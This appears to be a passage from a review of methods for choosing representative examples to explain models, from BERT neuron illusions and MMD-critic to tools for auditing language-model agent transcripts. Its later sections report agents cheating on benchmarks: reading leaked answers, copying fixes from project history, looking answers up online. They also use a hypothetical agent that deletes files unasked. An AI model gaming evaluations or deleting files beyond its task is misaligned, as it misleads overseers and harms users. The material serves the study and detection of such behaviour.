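Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the pool of sentences from which examples are chosen. BERT is a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron. For a given neuron, they examined the ten most activating sentences in each of four collections.

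For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each group of sentences suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings had nothing in common.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or random sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set was random.

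| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Patterns were as common for arbitrary mixtures of neurons as for real neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron represents the concept the pattern suggests. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

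Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's space of possible sentences, so a simple classifier could tell them apart. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction are likely to be neighbors with a shared topic. Some people also see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

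They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Merging the datasets first would often not be enough, because the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, the top ten from the merged data would all come from one dataset. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent precaution would be to record it in several buildings and summarize each separately.

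Some neurons do carry information that is consistent across all four collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs in a single collection and for 1.9 percent in all four. Chance would almost never produce such a trend in all four collections. The words most often involved were common ones such as "can" and "is", which readers would probably not notice in a list of ten sentences.

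### Examples from the whole activation range

A feature can also respond to different things at different strengths. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an image feature that activates most strongly on pictures of a tennis ball. At lower activations, the images show green surfaces and court-like line markings, often with no visible ball. Someone who saw only the top images would describe it as a tennis-ball feature.

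The usual remedy is showing examples from the whole range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that descriptions scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole distribution of activations, or from each of several bands within it, than when they came only from the top. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also samples the full range, then groups the examples by which parts of the network produced the activation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups sentences by meaning and writes a separate description for each group, but it samples only high activations, so it could still miss something like the tennis court.

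A description also needs testing on inputs that its writer did not see. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of Wikipedia articles to write descriptions and a separate set to test them. Each set has about 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

In many tests, a language model uses the description to predict only whether the feature will be active on a given text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) criticizes this because a description could pass without distinguishing strong activation from weak. In its own test, the model uses the description to rank three texts with low, medium and high activation. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model writes each description from ten documents, some drawn from several activation bands and others where the feature is inactive. A model then uses the description to predict which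 band each of 50 documents came from. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true bands.

Even scores from held-out inputs can depend heavily on which examples the program happened to draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored up to about 270 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They repeated the scoring while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

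ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(between) is the variance in scores between features, and σ²(within) is the variance in the same feature's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives the results for detection, the most stable of the four tests. In this test, a language model uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature.

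| What changed | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description changed the scores little, but drawing new examples from the same collection changed them so much that the ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another. This instability was not visible in the average detection scores, which for Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. A feature may legitimately score differently on computer code than on Wikipedia, but the rankings also disagreed between two general text collections.

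Van der Ben and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws. Studies of policy summaries that make only one summary per agent have the same weakness. However, the ICC measures only whether scores are consistent, and the detection test compares top-activating texts with random ones, so a description of the tennis-ball feature that omitted the court could score well every time.

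### Typical examples and the exceptions to them

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) propose showing both *prototypes*, which are typical cases, and *criticisms*, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. They argue that people tend to overgeneralize from typical examples and that criticisms can counteract this.

Their algorithm, MMD-critic, chooses prototypes that minimize the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the prototypes and the whole pool. For n items x in the pool and m prototypes z, its square is

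MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The function k measures how similar two items are, and each sum runs over all pairs. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many items in the pool, and the last penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. The program then looks for criticisms where the following difference is far from zero in either direction:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

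The first term is the average similarity of x to the pool, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. Another term rewards variety among the criticisms.

Suppose k is 1 when two steps are in the same kind of state and 0 otherwise. For the warehouse robot, the value of f at each kind of state is then the share of recorded steps in that kind of state minus the share of prototypes in it, and MMD² is the sum of the squares of these differences. The best four prototypes are three corridor steps and one junction step.

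| State | Share of steps | Share of prototypes | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 0.70 | 0.75 | -0.05 |
| Junction | 0.20 | 0.25 | -0.05 |
| Person in path | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Top of stairs | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The first criticism is the person, which has the largest difference. The second would be another corridor or junction, because the method ignores the sign of f. The stairs come last because they are so rare that leaving them out has little overall effect. Multiplying each difference by the gap between the best and worst action values would move the stairs up to second.

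In a pilot study, participants assigned animal photographs to groups such as red fox and kit fox. They were right 87.5 percent of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with the same number of images but only prototypes, 55 percent with the same number of random images, and 56 percent with 100 images of each species. The study had only four participants, a limitation that Jitkrittum (2017) raises in slides about the paper, so the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms could easily be chance.

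Criticisms in a policy summary might also attract too much attention. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), a language model revises a policy after being shown some of the policy's runs. Given the best, worst and median runs, the model focused too much on vivid failures. The final system shows it the median run with statistics about the rest, including the number of successes and failures. Human viewers may need similar statistics, since collisions dominated people's impressions in the pilot study by Menkes and colleagues.

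### Covering the reasons for decisions

While MMD-critic compares the examples themselves, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) chooses examples by the reasons behind the model's decisions. Its method, LIME, explains one decision by changing the input in many small ways and fitting a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which features of the input mattered, such as particular words in a text.

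A second method, SP-LIME, uses these explanations to choose a set V of at most B examples, where B is the budget. Let W be the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of example i. The importance of the feature is

Iⱼ = √(Σ Wᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the examples. The coverage of V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations. Like SCOT, the program builds the set greedily, which guarantees at least 63 percent of the highest possible coverage.

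Suppose five clips of the warehouse robot come with explanations in which every weight is either 0 or 1:

| Clip | What the robot does | Features that mattered | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops for a person in an aisle | Shelf distance, person | 3.41 |
| B | Stops for a person at the end of an aisle | Shelf distance, person | 3.41 |
| C | Drives to the charger | Shelf distance, battery level | 3.00 |
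| D | Drives along an aisle | Shelf distance | 2.00 |
| E | Turns away from the stairs | Edge sensor, map | 2.00 |

Shelf distance matters in four clips, so its importance is √4, or 2. The person matters in two clips and has an importance of √2, or 1.41. The other three features each matter in one clip and have an importance of 1. With a budget of two clips, the program can start with clip A. B or D would then add nothing, C would add 1 for the battery, and E would add 2 for the edge sensor and the map. The program picks E, for a total coverage of 5.41 out of a possible 6.41. Taking the two clips with the highest individual coverage would give A and B, which cover only 3.41.

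Coverage counts a feature once it appears, regardless of how it affects the robot's behavior. If the robot swerved around the person in clip B instead of stopping, adding B to A would still not increase coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with two programs that classified texts as being about Christianity or atheism. One was right 94 percent of the time on texts from its original source but only 57 percent on new web pages, because it relied on irrelevant details such as email headers. The other scored 89 and 69 percent. Participants saw six texts with explanations for each program and picked the program they expected to do better in the real world. They chose correctly much more often when SP-LIME had selected the texts than when the texts were selected at random.

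No published policy summary seems to use MMD-critic. *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient* (2019) applies the same discrepancy measure to trajectories, but uses it to train policies that behave differently from earlier ones. It is less clear whether anyone has tried SP-LIME's coverage rule on a policy, though none of the summary methods described earlier uses it. Neither method needs action values, so both could work for agents that have none. MMD-critic would need a suitable measure of similarity between states, and SP-LIME would need an explanation of the agent's action at every step it considers.

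### Checking a feature and checking a policy

Finding out how a feature responds to a new input takes only one run of the network. *FADE* takes advantage of this by having a language model write new texts from a description and checking whether they activate the feature. Finding the robot's action in a single new state also takes only one run, but whether a delivery ends safely depends on hundreds of later actions, each of which changes the next state. Checking a description of a feature on 50 new texts takes 50 runs of the network, while checking 50 deliveries of 1,000 steps each takes 50,000 runs and a simulator to compute the result of every step.

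A feature's activation also shows only what the feature responds to, not what it does. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore tests descriptions against both the inputs that activate the feature and the changes in the model's output when the feature is stimulated. For an agent, the second test can connect a feature inside the network to the agent's behavior.

### Inside a maze-solving agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using one of the agents in which Langosco and colleagues had found goal misgeneralization. The agent, a simulated mouse, had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

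They first studied its behavior in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths separated, predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always predicting that it would. The mouse tended to go for cheese that was close by.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 *channels*. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high activations moved with the cheese. To test whether the mouse's behavior depended on these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely action at the choice point changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze,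 and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

In another test, they raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. Clips can't provide this kind of evidence, because the edit changed one internal signal without changing the image of the maze.

But moving the real cheese influenced the mouse's route more than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The 11 percent figure suggests that the channels carry some other information too. The evidence about the top-right corner is even weaker. Adding a certain pattern of activity made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

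Looking inside the network still required unfamiliar situations. Mini and colleagues identified the channels by moving the cheese around the maze. In the training mazes, where the cheese was always near the corner, a channel that tracked the cheese would have been much harder to distinguish from one that tracked the corner. The predictions that reached 82.4 percent accuracy used distances in the maze, not the channels, so it is still unclear whether reading the channels would improve predictions of where the mouse will go.

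Edits can also put a network into a condition it would never reach on its own. Mini and colleagues chose the strength of their edits by trial on one maze, and removed the cheese when measuring how well they could redirect the mouse. *From Input to Output* stimulates a feature only where it is already active, and adjusts the strength for each feature, to learn what the feature does in its normal context. Such experiments are also hard to run at scale. Van der Ben and colleagues note that automated descriptions can cover millions of features, which intervention methods currently cannot.

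## Choosing transcripts to represent a language-model agent

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. Its trajectory is a *transcript*. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a transcript typically includes the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the outputs the tools return. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, as *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes, so a reviewer may not have time to read even one in full. Anyone summarizing the agent has to choose both transcripts and passages within them.

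### Which selection rules still work

Most importance scores need action values, and a language-model agent usually has none. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, but these probabilities depend on wording as well as action. If two commands delete the same file, the model may split its probability evenly between them and look undecided even though it is certain to delete the file. Methods that teach a reward need a list of features whose weights the viewer can infer. Nobody has such a list for an agent that debugs code in one run and books flights in the next.

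| Selection rule | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Gap between action values | No, because the values are missing |
| Frequency | Yes, after a program sorts actions into types, since exact states almost never recur |
| Diversity | Yes, with a measure of similarity between texts |
| Disagreement between agents | Yes, if both start from the same point |
| Effect on the outcome | Yes, if evaluators can edit a saved run and resume it |

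*Frequency* is the simplest of these. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) sorts actions into types such as planning, reasoning and executing, then compares each agent's mix with the average. In samples from two agents that fix reported software problems, HyperAgent's most common action type was reasoning and SWE-Agent's was executing. Because the range of possible tasks is open, these figures partly reflect which tasks the evaluators chose. To measure disagreement, *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) counts how often two models take different first actions from the same initial state. Those actions lead to different situations, so comparing the models again requires returning both to a shared point.

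### Twenty deletions in a thousand transcripts

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts of a coding agent, and in 20 of them the agent deletes a file without being asked. A random sample of ten transcripts misses all 20 about 82 percent of the time. A reviewer would have to read 34 for a better than even chance of seeing such a deletion, and 138 for a 95 percent chance.

Reviewers can also pick transcripts by length or by whether the agent passed the task, as the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests for a first look at the data. Reading only the failed runs could miss deletions, because a run can pass with a file missing if the tests check only the change the user requested. If 16 of the 20 deletions happened in runs that passed, someone who read every failed run would find only four.

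A search for deletions could find all 20, but only if someone thought to search for them. A text search for the usual delete command would also return every deletion the user requested, and would miss files the agent deleted through a script. A language model can judge whether the user requested a deletion, but it will sometimes be wrong.

Comparing groups of transcripts can reveal behavior that no one thought to search for. Suppose half the transcripts come from an older model and half from a newer one. If the newer model made 18 of the 20 deletions, its deletion rate is 3.6 percent and the older model's is 0.4 percent, so a program that looks for differences could flag the deletions. If each model made ten, the program would find no difference in their deletion rates.

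### Searching and clustering with Docent

Docent, from the research organization Transluce, is mainly a search tool. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, describe how the first version worked:

1. The user loads a set of transcripts, with the correct solutions if they are available.
2. The user types a query, which can be as vague as whether the agent did anything irrelevant to the task.
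3. A language model searches every transcript and describes how each match fits the query.
4. A large model proposes groups for these descriptions, and a smaller one assigns each description to a group.
5. The reviewer sees the groups, along with summaries of the transcripts that link to the relevant passages.

Meng and colleagues investigated why GPT-4o got stuck on InterCode, a set of computer-security puzzles, and found that it often tried to use tools that were not installed. When they installed the tools and enabled internet access, the share of puzzles solved rose from 68.6 to 78 percent. Testing a fix in this way is a stronger check than rereading the passages because it shows that the problem affected the results.

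Docent also lets a user test the effect of a single passage. It saves the state of the agent's computer during a run, so the user can change what the agent saw or wrote and resume from there. In one security task, a search for unintended shortcuts found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the answer in a file left by accident. When Meng and colleagues removed the answer from the tool's output, the agent failed in ten further attempts. This is stronger evidence that the agent relied on the file if it usually succeeded with the answer visible.

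Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries often contain false positives and left measuring its accuracy to future work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used Docent on four benchmarks and found, for example, agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task.

Transluce's *Search and clustering* no longer recommends the workflow it describes as the main one. Users now ask a coding agent to write an *analysis plan*, as explained in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026). The plan's query steps select transcripts, and its reading steps have a language model analyze them and cite the passages that support its claims. In a demonstration, the first step selects 200 runs in which the agent under study solved its task, and the second flags possible cheating. Transluce introduced the plans partly because coding agents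 may cherry-pick examples, which the final output doesn't reveal. A reviewer can see from the first step of the demonstration plan that it excludes every failed run.

### Finding behavior that nobody searched for

A search can also fail because the language model doesn't recognize a problem it is shown. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, some agents copied the correct fix from the project's recorded history. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which rated it as routine until they gave it a report of the exploit.

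Their tool, Hodoscope, looks for actions that are more common in one group of transcripts than in others. The groups can be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks. A language model first describes what each action did and why, leaving out the names of files and libraries so that similar actions in different projects look alike. The program places these descriptions on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group fills each region. For a point p and a group g, it calculates

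Δ(p) = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

It then builds a review list for group g. At each step, it adds the action with the highest value of

w(Δ) × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The weight w increases with Δ, so the list favors actions that are both distinctive of the group and different from each other.

Zhong and colleagues tested the lists on three benchmarks where agents had cheated. The table gives the average position of the first cheating action.

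| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Diversity alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

A reviewer would have to look at 6 to 23 times as many actions with random selection. Selecting for diversity alone did worse than random selection, probably because it favors isolated oddities over repeated behavior. Comparing groups helped most on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1 percent of actions were cheating.

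A program with fixed rules decided which actions counted as cheating, and the researchers carried out the case studies themselves, so the results don't show how well other reviewers would recognize a problem on the list. But the finding on Commit0 has independent support. Hodoscope revealed that agents were using the project's history to recover the code they were supposed to write. After the maintainers removed that history, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

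Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, and a behavior that occurs in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster.

### Highlights chosen by a judge

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) both produces the transcripts and chooses among them. A researcher writes a short scenario, and a language model called the *auditor* acts it out with the model under test, inventing users, tools and results as needed. Another language model, the *judge*, scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The researcher then reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

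The judge also selects passages within each transcript, quoting the important moments before writing a summary based on them. The viewer highlights the quoted passages and lets the reader jump between them. Anthropic reports that the judge invented far fewer details when it had to quote first, and that the highlights made reading much faster. It gives no figures for either benefit and no measure of the judge's agreement with human readers. It recommends that users manually review a sample of transcripts to calibrate the judge.

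Anthropic measured the judge's consistency in preliminary experiments, and two scores from the same judge for the same transcript typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Different judges could also favor different models. GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than other judges did, so a researcher who read only the transcripts that GPT-5 scored highest might miss some of those models' worst behavior.

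Many of Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke misbehavior, so a model that deceives the user in 10 percent of the transcripts may do so far less often in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful as absolute figures, although comparisons between models are generally informative.

### Summarizing one very long run

Some runs are long enough to need their own summary. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. The run generated 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them in work delegated to other agents. Their program shows the run as a timeline that labels each of the main agent's 580 outputs, and readers can open the passage behind any label.

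Unlike a set of highlights, the timeline shows how often the agent did each activity, with two outputs labeled as forming hypotheses and 56 as reflecting. But each output gets only one label, so the agent may also have formed hypotheses while mainly doing something else.

Claude Opus 4.7, which had also acted as the agent, labeled every output five times and gave the same label each time for about 82 percent of outputs. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't show the labels are correct, since a model can repeat a mistake. They did not compare the labels with human ones.

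### Evidence that a reader can check

Readers can correct some of an analysis tool's mistakes if it returns the relevant passage rather than only a verdict. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes *scanners*, programs that each look for one kind of event. One scanner finds commands that failed because a tool was missing and returns each command with the number of the message it came from, so a reader can check it in seconds. If the scanner returned only "true", the reader would have to search the whole transcript.

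Suppose a scanner flags 18 of the 20 transcripts with unrequested deletions, and also flags 49 of the other 980 by mistake. A reader who sees only the total would conclude that the agent makes unrequested deletions in 6.7 percent of runs, more than three times the true rate. By reading the 67 cited passages, they can discard the 49 mistakes, but they won't find the two deletions that the scanner missed. A random sample of 50 unflagged transcripts would have only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of those two.

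*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners with human judgments on 742 transcripts. The scanners looked for flaws such as answers left where the agent could find them. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks but missed others, and their performance varied substantially between benchmarks, types of flaw and models. The human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often. Without it, though, they would have missed some of the flaws that were difficult or impossible for people to find unaided.

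Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must check, without finding a violation, to rule out a violation rate of 5 percent. They recommend about 75 if human graders catch 80 percent of violations, or about 120 if a scanner catches half. For a behavior as rare as the deletions, the same calculation gives about 190 and 300.

### Finding a fault and predicting the next one

A reviewer could read all 20 deletions and still not know which tasks will lead the agent to delete a file. The published accounts of Docent, Petri, Hodoscope and Transect report no test of whether reviewers predict an agent's behavior better after using these tools. Their evidence covers other questions, such as whether a reported problem is real, how quickly a reviewer finds a known problem and how consistently a model assigns labels.

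A direct test would need the same controls as a test of clips, including a comparison with randomly chosen passages. It would also need many more deletions than ordinary use produces, because someone who always predicted no deletion would be right for 98 percent of ordinary runs.
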